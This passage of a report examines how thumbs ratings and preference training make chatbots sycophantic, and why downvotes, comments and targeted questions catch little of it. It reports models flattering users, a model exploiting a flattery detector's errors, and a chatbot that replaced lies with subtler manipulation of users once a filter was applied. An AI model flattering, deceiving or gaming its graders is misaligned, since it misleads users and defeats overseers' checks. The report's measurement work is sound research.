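Neither study contradicts the formula for amplification, which requires the starting model to flatter some of the time. If example answers have already made a model agreeable, preference training has flattery to amplify. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three models, the preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did, which suggests that the preference data favored flattery. The resulting change was small compared with the sycophancy already present.

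The study offers only a limited defence of thumbs ratings. It used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and examined preference pairs rather than ratings from a live product. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so people's preferences may have affected the small models through those answers.

Replacing human raters with AI graders may not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI grader whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points more common than when the grader's instructions played down the same values. The researchers picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions. Still, a company that stopped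 using thumbs ratings could reintroduce the same bias through well-meaning instructions to an AI grader.

### Can a company keep the ratings and control the flattery?

Companies still have good reason to keep thumbs ratings. A thumbs-down often marks a real fault, and few other sources cover so many kinds of use. Ratings also partly reflect whether people find a product worth using. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that when the share of thumbs-up in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 5% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. This supports using ratings to measure satisfaction, although people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

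A moderate weight can bring some of these benefits with tolerable drawbacks. With a weight of 0.1, Meta's chatbot received more hearts and lost about 5% of its helpfulness score, and the researchers saw none of the repeated goodbyes. They recommend trying several weights and comparing the results. This works for faults the developer measures, but Meta's comparison would not have revealed an increase in flattery because none of its scores measured flattery.

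A more direct remedy is to penalize flattery itself. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the lunch example with $w = 1$, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, so subtracting 0.1 from its score removes the advantage and leaves every other reward unchanged. A larger penalty would push flattery below its starting level.

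According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5, scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These tests measured flattery in samples of the answers, which the April tests had not done, instead of inferring it from users' approval.

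The improvement is large enough to show that training a popular chatbot doesn't have to make it flattering. It doesn't show how much weight thumbs ratings can have before a penalty no longer offsets them, because OpenAI doesn't say whether those ratings were still one of the reward signals.

A penalty also works only on flattery that the scoring system recognises. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement, and that a model may learn to exploit the agreement detector's errors. Williams and colleagues saw such evasion when they used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The filter often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot replaced its lies with harder-to-spot attempts to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Adding ordinary safety examples worked less well,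 even when they made up three quarters of the data.

A company can also lose some users' approval by making its model less flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some ChatGPT users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company in that position has a reason to weaken its penalty on flattery, and if it judges the result by ratings and return visits, the change will look like an improvement.

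## How many flattering answers would a count of downvotes catch?

With plausible figures, a count of downvotes catches about one flattering answer in a thousand, and the count falls as flattery becomes more common. A company that relaxes its controls on flattery therefore can't rely on thumbs-down ratings to warn it if the model becomes too agreeable. Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this, because the change in the count is in the wrong direction as well as small.

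### The thumbs-down as a test

We can judge a thumbs-down like a medical screening test, using three numbers. The base rate is the share of all answers that are flattering. Sensitivity is the share of flattering answers that get a thumbs-down, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other answers that get one. A thumbs-down is evidence of flattery only if sensitivity is higher than the false-alarm rate. Otherwise, an answer with a thumbs-down is no more likely to be flattering than one picked at random.

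Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 5,000 are flattering, a base rate of 5%. Users rate 1% of the flattering answers and 1% of the others. They give a thumbs-down to 10% of the flattering answers they rate and 15% of the others. The others include good answers as well as broken, rude and unwelcome ones. These figures are invented, and the fractions below are averages.

| Kind of answer | Answers | Ratings | Thumbs-down |
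|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Other | 95,000 | 950 | 142.5 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 147.5 |

The test catches 5 of the 5,000 flattering answers, a sensitivity of 0.1%. Of the rest, 45 get a thumbs-up and the others get no rating. The false-alarm rate is 0.15%, so the test is more likely to flag an answer that isn't flattering than one that is.

If staff read every downvoted answer, they would find 5 flattering ones among about 148, or 3.4%. They would find a higher share by reading answers at random, since 5% of all answers are flattering. The share is slightly higher still among upvoted answers, where 45 of about 853 are flattering, or 5.3%.

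Some of the false alarms are probably candid answers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from the Chicago Human+AI Lab that writes critical comments on research papers. They had an AI judge infer the likely reason for each of 283 downvotes. In 63 cases (22%), the comment was correct and the paper's author had apparently dismissed it. The researchers checked some of these by hand and thought a few were minor points. These users had asked for criticism of their work, so one might expect them to take it better than a founder who hopes to hear that a business plan is good.

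### What happens when flattery doubles

Now suppose an update doubles the number of flattering answers to 10,000 and changes nothing else. Users rate 100 of them and give 10 a thumbs-down. They also rate 900 of the other answers and give 135 a thumbs-down. Total downvotes fall from 147.5 to 145, and the downvote rate (the share of ratings that are thumbs-down) falls from 14.75% to 14.5%. On the company's dashboard, the update looks like a small improvement.

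The reason is easiest to see in a formula. Let $f$ be the share of answers that are flattering, and let $d_F$ and $d_O$ be the shares of thumbs-down among ratings of flattering and other answers. If users rate both kinds equally often, the downvote rate is

$$D = f d_F + (1-f)d_O = d_O - f(d_O - d_F)$$

With the figures above, the downvote rate is $D = 0.15 - 0.05f$. Each flattering answer replaces one that users would have been more likely to mark down, so the rate falls from 15% if the model never flatters to 10% if it always does. If a company set an alert for downvote rates above 16%, for example, no amount of flattery would trigger it.

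The number of flattering answers with a thumbs-down does double, from 5 to 10. But the company can't see this unless someone reads the downvoted answers and picks out the flattering ones.

### How many ratings an A/B test needs

Running both versions over the same period, as an A/B test does, makes small differences easier to detect. To find the number of ratings such a test needs, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two downvote rates. By the usual standards, a test should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of ratings needed for each version is then approximately

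$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80% standards. For rates of 14.75% and 14.5%, the formula gives about 313,000 ratings in each arm of the test. If users rate 1% of answers, each arm needs about 31 million answers.

Few companies could run a test that large. Han and colleagues' test at Meta had about a million prompts per arm, so a 1% rating rate would have produced about 10,000 ratings per arm. With that many ratings, a test could reliably detect the change in downvotes only if flattery rose from 5% of answers to about a third.

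The formula also assumes that ratings are independent, but some users rate many answers and tend to rate them similarly. If each rater leaves five ratings on average, with a correlation of 0.2 between ratings from the same person, a standard correction multiplies the required number by 1.8, to more than 560,000 per arm.

The most popular chatbots might still reach these numbers. But a successful test would show with high confidence that the more flattering version gets fewer downvotes. A company that treats downvotes as faults would see this as a reason to launch that version, much as OpenAI did with its favourable A/B tests in April 2025.

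By the same formula, reading about 430 randomly chosen answers from each version would be enough to detect a rise in flattery from 5% to 10%. This assumes that the reader recognises flattery reliably, which even careful annotators don't always do, so a real check would need more answers, though still far fewer than 313,000.

### When the alarm would work

If the two downvote rates are reversed, so that users give a thumbs-down to 15% of the flattering answers they rate and 10% of the others, about 7.3% of downvotes fall on flattering answers. Reading rated answers at random would find flattery in 5% of them. If flattery doubles to 10% of rated answers, the downvote rate rises from 10.25% to 10.5%.

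Even when users dislike flattering answers slightly more than other answers, downvotes catch an average of only 7.5 of the 5,000 flattering answers, and detecting the rise takes about 233,000 ratings in each arm. Most downvotes still concern something else, so they are not a practical warning.

A count of downvotes can detect an increase in flattery that users find grating. Suppose they give a thumbs-down to 60% of the flattering answers they rate, against 15% of the others. Flattering answers then make up about 17% of downvotes. Doubling the share of flattering answers raises the downvote rate from 17.25% to 19.5%, a change that about 4,600 ratings in each arm of a test are enough to detect. If users rate 1% of answers, that requires 460,000 answers per arm, well within the size of Meta's test.

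Downvotes could therefore give a useful warning of answers with stock compliments that annoy most people. They would show that something had changed across the product, but they would catch only 0.6% of these answers, because users leave 99% of answers unrated.

### Who rates, and how often

Published figures suggest that a rating rate of 1% is about right for ordinary use. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and Cider Chat, the company's internal coding assistant. Developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which the researchers attributed to a lack of motivation to interrupt their work. The ratings came from only about 120 of 6,300 conversations, and this slight clustering makes the assumption of independent ratings doubtful.

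Other products vary widely in how often users give ratings. Users of OpenAIReview voted on 2.5% of the 27,587 comments they were shown, while Meta's users gave hearts to about 0.1% of answers. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, an evaluation of chatbots for rheumatology, users rated 42.5% of 6,291 answers. People who use a chatbot as part of an evaluation probably feel that their opinion is wanted. A rate this high would catch more flattering answers, but it wouldn't change which answers people dislike.

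The share of ratings that are thumbs-down also varies, from 7% in the rheumatology evaluation to 20% among Claude users and 41% on OpenAIReview. The 15% in the example is within this range. The five-point gap between flattering and other answers is harder to check, because none of these products has separate published figures for flattering answers. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their view of reality, which suggests a gap in the same direction but doesn't show its size.

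People who rate are not a random sample of users either. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs buttons, although the association was weak. Among 78 people who had never given feedback in the product, about a third said they didn't know they could, which was the most common reason.

Of the respondents who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% of turns rated on Cider Chat unless a small group leaves many of the ratings or people overestimate how often they rate. The researchers recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts and asked about feedback when screening other candidates, so we can't tell from the survey how common such raters are. But if frequent users leave most of the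 ratings, the data will over-represent people who like the chatbot enough to keep using it, including some who like its flattery.

### If annoyed users rate more often

People with a complaint have more reason to speak up, and in typed messages users do express dissatisfaction more often than satisfaction. Nam and colleagues classified the developers' follow-up messages and found that about 7% of all turns expressed negative sentiment and 1% positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) found a similar imbalance in a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn, 13,582 included dissatisfaction and 5,447 included satisfaction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that negative feedback was frequent in later turns and positive feedback was rare.

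Thumbs ratings, unlike typed feedback, are mostly positive in every product above that reports both kinds. A likely reason is that a typed complaint can get the user a better answer immediately, while a thumbs-down usually can't. Praise has no such use, and according to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), satisfied users often end the conversation without comment. Annoyed users are therefore more vocal in text, but may not be more likely to press a button.

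The original example assumed that users who would choose thumbs-down were as likely to rate as users who would choose thumbs-up. The table below changes that assumption in three ways, and the last column shows what happens when flattery doubles.

| Who rates | Flattering answers caught, of 5,000 | Share of downvotes on flattering answers | Downvote rate before and after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
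| Everyone equally (original example) | 5 | 3.4% | 14.75% → 14.5% |
| Annoyed users three times as often | 15 | 3.4% | 34.2% → 33.7% |
| Annoyed users three times as often, except when flattery is the cause | 5 | 1.2% | 33.7% → 32.7% |
| Users pleased by flattery twice as often | 5 | 3.4% | 14.1% → 13.3% |

If annoyed users are three times as likely to rate, the test catches three times as many flattering answers. But it also produces three times as many false alarms, so the share of downvotes that go to flattering answers doesn't change. The downvote rate is much higher, but it still falls when flattery doubles.

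The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because a program that won't run is more likely to provoke a thumbs-down than an unnecessary compliment is. If only the more serious annoyances make people rate more often, flattery becomes an even smaller part of the complaints. Extra ratings from delighted users also make the problem worse, by adding thumbs-up that lower the share of downvotes. In the last row, doubling the flattery appears to improve the product by about 0.8 percentage points, over three times as much as in the original example.

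Annoyance would make downvotes better than random reading at finding flattery only if users were more inclined to report flattery than other faults. At the original downvote rates, a user annoyed by flattery would have to be more than one and a half times as likely to leave a rating as a user annoyed by something else.

### As other faults disappear

The downvote rate can also change for reasons unrelated to flattery. Suppose the update that doubles flattery also makes the chatbot better at code, and the downvote rate for other answers drops from 15% to 12%. The overall rate falls from 14.75% to 11.8%. Without the extra flattery, it would have fallen to 11.9%. The company would see a large improvement in both cases, and in practice it couldn't tell from the 0.1-point difference whether flattery had doubled.

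The mix of complaints can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the coding improves and flattery stays at 5% of answers, flattering answers rise from 3.4% to 4.2% of downvotes. A company that read its downvoted conversations might conclude that flattery was growing, when other complaints had only become less common. To avoid this mistake, it would have to measure flattering answers as a share of all answers instead of all complaints.

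Something like this may have happened in the Claude data. Software development was the largest category of rated conversations, but its share fell between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve and basic failures become rarer, people may leave fewer ratings about those failures, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample. This can't explain the whole rise in conversations with disempowerment potential, because the rate also rose within the highest-risk topics. The researchers also took roughly the same number of ratings from each full month, so their data can't show whether the total number of complaints rose or fell.

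In the same data, the positivity rate typically changed by about 1.4 percentage points from one month to the next between October 2024 and October 2025. It dropped by 2.3 points in September 2025 and rose by 2.5 in October. With about 43,000 ratings a month, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than half a point. Doubling the flattery in the example changes the rate by a quarter of a point, so a company watching the monthly figures would be unlikely to notice it, even with unlimited ratings.

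Fixing other faults could eventually make downvotes more informative about flattery. If the downvote rate for other answers fell to 8%, below the 10% for flattering ones, doubling the share of flattering answers would correctly raise the overall rate, but only from 8.1% to 8.2%. An A/B test would need more than a million ratings in each arm to detect that change. A company also can't calibrate a downvote alarm once and rely on it, because the same increase in flattery may lower the downvote rate one year and raise it the next.

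The group of people who rate answers can also change. In Nam and colleagues' study, developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, and many other things affect whether people return. Suppose some users who dislike flattery leave, and the downvote rate for flattering answers falls from 10% to 6%. The overall downvote rate then drops from 14.75% to 14.55%, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

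### Harm that appears after the rating

A founder who gave the praise a thumbs-up might want to change the rating once the lunch business starts losing money. According to *Constraining Participation*, ChatGPT's interface at the time of the survey did not let users change a rating after submitting it.

A count of downvotes could catch considerably more flattering answers if users later corrected their ratings. In the original example, 45 users gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up. If a fifth of them later changed it to a thumbs-down, flattering answers would account for 14 of about 157 downvotes, or 8.9%, and doubling the flattery would raise the overall downvote rate from 15.65% to 16.3%. The downvote rate would rise with flattery if more than about 6% of these users changed their ratings and nobody changed a rating of any other answer.

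That proviso matters because other answers can also turn out badly, such as code with a hidden bug. Even if a button let people change old ratings, few would probably use it. The founder would have to connect the loss with a conversation from weeks earlier, find that conversation, and blame the chatbot instead of bad luck or poor cooking.

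## What can the written reasons for a downvote recover?

A short comment can show whether a user pressed thumbs-down because of flattery, because of some other fault, or because the answer was right but unwelcome. A company that reads these comments can exclude many of the downvotes that weren't about flattery from its count. It will still miss nearly all flattering answers, because people who enjoy flattery have no reason to downvote it.

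### What the forms ask

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users explain a thumbs-down. In ChatGPT, users press thumbs-down, tap "Select an issue" and can choose "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's help page on reporting content. Claude's form has a list of issue types and a box labelled "What was unsatisfying about this response", as Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai* shows. Gemini users can select a reason and add text after either a good or a bad rating. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* lists "Offensive / Unsafe" as one reason and says that trained staff review the feedback together with the conversation.

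None of these pages mentions a category for flattery or excessive agreement. They don't list every category, so one may exist. If it doesn't, a user who dislikes being flattered has to choose a vaguer category or type out the complaint.

The instructions may also discourage some users from reporting flattery. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* tells users that they can press thumbs-down if a response was "unhelpful", which isn't how most people would describe praise they enjoyed. Some people can't comment. Gemini doesn't accept extra feedback from school accounts or some work accounts, and Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains how an organisation's owner can switch ratings off. Comments may therefore under-represent flattery in work tasks. Some Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study complained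 that ChatGPT acted as a yes-man in such tasks and didn't push back on flawed proposals.

### Four kinds of downvote

Sorting downvotes into four kinds helps in detecting flattery. The comments in this table are invented, and each could come from the founder of the lunch business.

| Kind of downvote | Example comment |
|---|---|
| Flattery noticed | "You called my plan brilliant and never mentioned that I lose $2 a box." |
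| Another fault | "The packaging supplier you recommended doesn't exist." |
| Correct but unwelcome answer | "Why are you so negative? I just wanted some encouragement." |
| No usable reason | "Bad." |

Real users write complaints of the first kind. In *Ask HN*, zyruh asked users of the forum Hacker News what they disliked about ChatGPT. One user, who wanted a chatbot that pushed back, listed sycophancy first and added, "Too often I am misled into giant waste of time".

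A founder who complains about the missing $2 wants more candour, while one who complains about negativity wants less. Without their comments, a company has two identical thumbs-down, and training on them teaches the model to avoid both the praise the first founder received and the warning the second received. Avoiding the praise is an improvement, but avoiding the warning makes the model more flattering.

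A thumbs-down without a written reason can come from someone who liked the answer. In *I’m confused about the thumbs up/down in regards to the following message*, a ChatGPT user describes a notice that content may violate OpenAI's policies, with instructions to give the response a thumbs-down if the warning was mistaken. The user had received a good answer with a mistaken warning, and didn't know whether a thumbs-down would apply to the answer or the warning.

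The comment alone isn't always enough either, so someone has to check the answer too. "This is wrong" is a fair complaint if the answer is wrong, but if the answer is right, the user has rejected a correction. One student in Bo and colleagues' experiment did this when a chatbot correctly told them that their program was overfitting.

tianpan.co's *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends such a check for a sample of downvoted answers. A human or a stronger AI model would label each answer right or wrong before the company used the ratings in training. This also works for downvotes without comments, though it can't show why a user disliked a correct answer. The user may have had a good reason, such as a condescending tone or a page of text in reply to a simple question.

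### Keeping unwelcome corrections out of training

Companies can use downvoted conversations as training data. Anthropic, for example, doesn't normally train on conversations from its commercial products, but may train on one that a user submits with a thumbs rating. If the company doesn't filter out downvotes on correct but unwelcome answers, the model may learn to stop correcting people.

In the lunch plan example, the candid answer received 25 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, a positivity rate of 71%, compared with 95% for the praise. If 7 of the 10 downvotes came from people who just didn't want to hear about the loss, excluding those votes would raise the candid answer's rate to 89% and narrow the gap from 24 percentage points to 6.

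But if only three in ten of these users explain their downvotes, the company can identify about two of the seven from comments, and removing those raises the rate only to about 76%. Checking every downvoted answer for accuracy would find more of these downvotes, but might also discard fair complaints about manner. Neither method affects the thumbs-up that users gave to the praise, so the ratings would still favour it.

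Nguyen and colleagues' study of OpenAIReview gives a rough idea of how common such downvotes are when people ask for criticism. This table shows the likely reasons for the 283 downvotes on the tool's comments about research papers.

| Likely reason for the downvote | Downvotes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flagged something that wasn't a problem | 109 | 38.5% |
| The comment was correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
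| The comment was valid but trivial | 49 | 17.3% |
| The tool asked for an unreasonable amount of detail | 43 | 15.2% |
| The tool misread garbled text from the file | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

Removing the 63 downvotes on correct comments would raise the tool's positivity rate from 59% to 65%. However, the AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, supplied the reasons for the downvotes, not the users. Users could leave text about a whole review, but on a single comment they could only vote or mark it as resolved. The judge saw only the comment and the paper, yet it called only one downvote unclear. This shows that a model can suggest a plausible reason for almost any downvote, but not that it has found the user's reason.

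The researchers checked 26 of the labels by hand and agreed with 23. All three disagreements were about whether a correct comment was substantive or trivial, so they treat the 22% as an upper limit. One person cast 41 of the 283 downvotes, all on a single paper. Leaving that paper out didn't change the order of the categories.

The study also found that authors marked 41% of downvoted comments as resolved, compared with 24% of upvoted ones. Nguyen and colleagues think that some authors used the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with. But some may have fixed a real problem and given the comment a thumbs-down because they resented it. A written reason from the author would show which of these had happened.

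### What people write when they can explain

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed 7,434 Americans four AI answers each on issues such as gun control and abortion. Some were a model's ordinary answers, some argued for one side, and some presented both sides. Participants rated each answer and wrote at least 60 characters about what they had liked or disliked.

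The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to draft common reasons from samples of these comments, then edited the drafts into a list of 25 reasons for liking an answer and 22 for disliking one. A smaller model then matched each strongly favourable or unfavourable comment to the lists. The researchers gave it the comment but not the AI's answer, so that it wouldn't attribute to people observations they hadn't mentioned. A company that classifies its own feedback should probably also withhold the answer at this step, and look at the conversation afterwards.

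One of the reasons for liking an answer is that it agrees with the reader's view. The model identified this reason in 24% of favourable comments on ordinary answers and 36% of those on one-sided answers. The 22 reasons for disliking an answer don't include agreeing too much.

The most common complaint was that an answer was one-sided, but this complaint probably came mainly from people who disagreed with the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of one-sided answers was about 0.75 among people who shared the answer's view and less than 0.5 among the rest. A company that counted complaints about bias would therefore probably miss answers biased in the user's favour.

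The study doesn't show that nobody objects to flattery. Participants read answers to a stranger's question, so the AI couldn't praise them or adapt to their views. A rare complaint could also have been absent from the samples GPT-5 used.

The model may also have assigned too many reasons to comments. The published percentages imply an average of nearly five reasons per favourable comment on an ordinary answer, which seems high for comments that could be as short as 60 characters. The model may have labelled general approval as specific reasons.

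Fixed categories can also hide the difference between a fault and an unwelcome correction. About a quarter of the unfavourable comments fell under a heading for answers that ignored the reader's perspective. That heading covers answers that assume bad faith, which is a fault, and answers that correct the premise of a question, which may be what the question needs. One participant disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". The written complaint is clear, but a category label would lose most of it.

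### How often do people mention flattery unprompted?

Few people name flattery when they describe their frustrations with AI. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 AI chatbot users in late 2025, mostly technology workers and students. They included an open question about the models' most frustrating limitation. Of the 170 people who answered, 5 (2.9%) named sycophancy, while 38 (22.4%) named hallucination, in which a model makes up facts or sources, and 26 (15.3%) named censorship, such as refusals of reasonable requests.

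Awan and colleagues warn that these counts indicate roughly what was on people's minds, not how common each problem is. They recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and didn't have a second person code the answers independently. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 1% to 7%. The question also asked about the *most* frustrating limitation, so someone who disliked flattery but disliked invented sources more would probably have mentioned only the invented sources.

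Few of these experienced users mentioned flattery when asked about frustrations in general, even though most used AI every day and many had probably read about the ChatGPT update of April 2025. A typical user therefore probably won't mention it in an optional text box. The low figure can't show how many of the other 165 had received flattering answers without minding or noticing.

### What a comment adds to a thumbs-down

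Written feedback is valuable partly because users know things that an AI model can't infer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this by planting errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. A model damaged each answer in four ways: swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a key name, or reversing a condition. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive user accounts became an instruction to delete all user accounts.

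The same model and a smaller one then revised the 2,000 damaged answers using different amounts of feedback. A stronger model checked whether each revision fixed the planted error. The table shows the share of errors fixed. Its two middle rows are based on a sample of the answers.

| What the feedback contained | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
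| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is the closest to a bare thumbs-down. For the larger model, a description of the problem produced nearly twice the improvement of a bare statement that there was one, and an explanation of how to fix it produced nearly three times the improvement. (Elsewhere in the paper, the smaller model's figures are somewhat lower, but the gain from full feedback is similar.)

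Omitted details are the most relevant to flattery, since flattering answers often leave out a problem. The larger model restored 85% of the omitted details without feedback and 95% when told what to fix.

Feedback also helped with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The larger model resolved 89% of them with the user's feedback and 70% without it, while the smaller model resolved 53% with it and 26% without it. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors because human checkers agreed much less with the AI judge about what counted as fixed. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.24 for the real complaints and 0.81 for the planted errors.

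The experiments didn't test flattery, and the planted errors made feedback look more dependable than it is in a chat product. Every piece of feedback pointed to a real error, because the model that planted the error also wrote the feedback. A founder who hasn't noticed the $2 loss can't tell the chatbot to mention it. And if a user reports an error in a correct answer, a model that follows the feedback may make the answer worse.

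To select real complaints, the researchers used a model to discard feedback that reflected a personal preference, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and only later saying that it should be vegan. The model discarded about half of the complaints. This filter is sensible, but it might also discard "stop praising everything I write", which sounds like a matter of taste even when the praise hides real faults.

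For a company, the paper's most important result is that AI judges often miss the improvements that feedback produces. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the planted errors that the larger model fixed only when given feedback, and had an AI judge choose between the corrected answer and the one that was still wrong. The judge chose the corrected answer only 55% of the time. For the real complaints, it chose the corrected answer in 34% of such cases.

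A company that used an AI judge to decide whether users' comments were worth reading could therefore wrongly conclude that they weren't. The researchers also found that a model was worse at judging corrections to errors it couldn't fix without help. An AI grader may likewise struggle with flattery that only the user can recognise. Some of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study caught ChatGPT flattering them because they already knew how good their writing was. A comment such as "I know this draft is weak" gives the company a fact that may not appear elsewhere in the conversation.

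### From complaints to a count of flattery

Unlike a count of downvotes, a count of comments that mention flattery rises when noticeable flattery becomes more common. The chatbot in the earlier example flatters in 5% of its answers. In a million answers, users downvote 50 flattering answers and 1,425 others. If 30% of these users write a comment, and half of those commenting on a flattering answer mention the flattery, the company receives about 440 comments, of which 7 or 8 mention flattery.

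If users make this complaint only when it is justified, every such comment is about a flattering answer, compared with 3.4% of all downvotes. If flattery doubles and users' habits don't change, the number of these comments doubles to 15, while the overall downvote rate falls slightly. By the same standards as before, an A/B test that counts these comments would need about 3 million answers in each arm to detect the doubling, roughly a tenth of what a test using the downvote rate would need.

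But those 7 or 8 comments come from a million answers that include 50,000 flattering ones. They also cover only flattery that users notice and dislike, which is more likely to be compliments than one-sided arguments. The count can also rise without any increase in flattery, for example if news coverage of a sycophantic chatbot teaches more people to recognise flattery and name it.

Some users will sense a problem with a flattering answer but describe it as a different fault. In Stray and colleagues' list, complaints about tone cover both condescending and unrealistically cheerful answers. Awan and colleagues' category for wordiness includes excessive preambles, some of which may have been compliments. A user who acted on false encouragement might call the answer inaccurate. Staff who search only for words like "sycophantic" would miss all of these complaints, so they should also read a sample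 of the conversations behind complaints about tone, length and accuracy.

Comments left with a thumbs-up are also worth reading, and Gemini's form already collects them. In the same example, users give a thumbs-up to 450 flattering answers, nine times as many as get a thumbs-down. If only 5% of those users comment, they leave about 22 comments, more than the 15 that accompany downvotes on flattering answers. Most won't mention flattery, but a comment such as "finally, someone who agrees with me" is a good reason to read the conversation and check whether the user was right.

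Favourable comments can also identify candid answers that people valued. One participant in Stray and colleagues' study praised an answer about the minimum wage, saying "I didn't think of it that way before". Another liked that an answer on gun control didn't "sugar-coat" its position. A company could train its model on answers like these, which would offset some of the thumbs-up that flattery receives.

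The conversation attached to a comment can be useful even when the comment isn't. Anthropic tested newer models for sycophancy using real conversations about personal guidance that people had shared through its feedback button. A test like this can reveal flattery regardless of what the user thought of the original answer, as long as they shared the conversation.

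## What can targeted questions recover, and what do they still miss?

A company can check for flattery by asking a random sample of users a targeted question, a short question about one named quality of an answer, such as whether it pointed out problems. The sample includes satisfied users as well as those who would complain, and the company can ask days later, when users know more about how the advice turned out. A good question measures flattery much better than a count of downvotes does, but it still misses many flattering answers, so a company also needs a check that doesn't depend on users noticing anything.

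### What to ask

A question's wording determines whether users must notice flattery before they can report it. The founder of the lunch business, for example, might have received only praise and believed it.

| Question | Must the user have noticed flattery? | The founder's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Was this too agreeable?" | Yes | "No" |
| "Did it point out problems with your plan?" | No | "No" |
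| "Did it change your mind, and why?" | No | "No, it confirmed what I thought" |
| "How sure are you that the plan will work?" | No | "Very sure" |

Asking whether the answer was too agreeable calls for a judgment this founder can't make. It also hints that something was wrong, which may lead other users to complain about warranted agreement. For the question about problems, the founder only has to report what the answer contained, so the "no" is correct and useful. But a user with a sound plan might also say "no", so somebody still has to check whether the plan had a problem to point out.

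Asking users whether an answer changed their minds can produce informative explanations, such as "yes, I hadn't counted the packaging". But flattery usually strengthens a view the user already holds, and that user may say that nothing changed. Asking about confidence avoids this problem. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery shifted people's confidence in their own conduct much more than their ratings of the answer. A company could ask about confidence in an A/B test and compare the average for each version. Higher confidence would be a good reason to read some of the conversations, though it isn't always a fault, because an accurate answer can reassure people too.

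*The Social Sycophancy Scale* provides tested wordings. In three studies, 877 people read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else, then rated the chatbot on a list of statements. The researchers narrowed the list to eight statements in three groups, which cover uncritical agreement (for example, whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions), obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery), and excitement.

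In two of the studies, the chatbot had instructions either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. Readers scored the flattering version much higher for uncritical agreement (4.46 against 2.70 on a five-point scale in one study, 4.20 against 3.01 in the other). If the scores follow bell curves, a random reader of a flattering conversation would give a higher score than a random reader of a challenging one about 94% of the time in the first study and 83% in the second. The corresponding figure for quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' live chat was 59%.

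Scores for uncritical agreement were almost uncorrelated with trust in the chatbot (−0.01 and 0.02) and with the perceived quality of its information (−0.08 and 0.00). Trust correlated negatively with obsequiousness (−0.26 and −0.34) and positively with excitement (0.24 and 0.25). An overall rating may therefore reflect a chatbot's fawning or enthusiasm but show almost nothing about whether it agreed too readily, so a company that wants to measure uncritical agreement has to ask about it specifically.

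These readers had an easier task than real users do, because they were judging a chatbot's replies to a stranger and the two versions had opposite instructions. The statements also measure agreement but not whether it was warranted. In the first study, where no chatbot was told to challenge anyone, disagreement was so rare that the researchers dropped the statements about it from their analysis. If a commercial chatbot hardly ever disagrees, a question about disagreement will get nearly the same answer from everyone.

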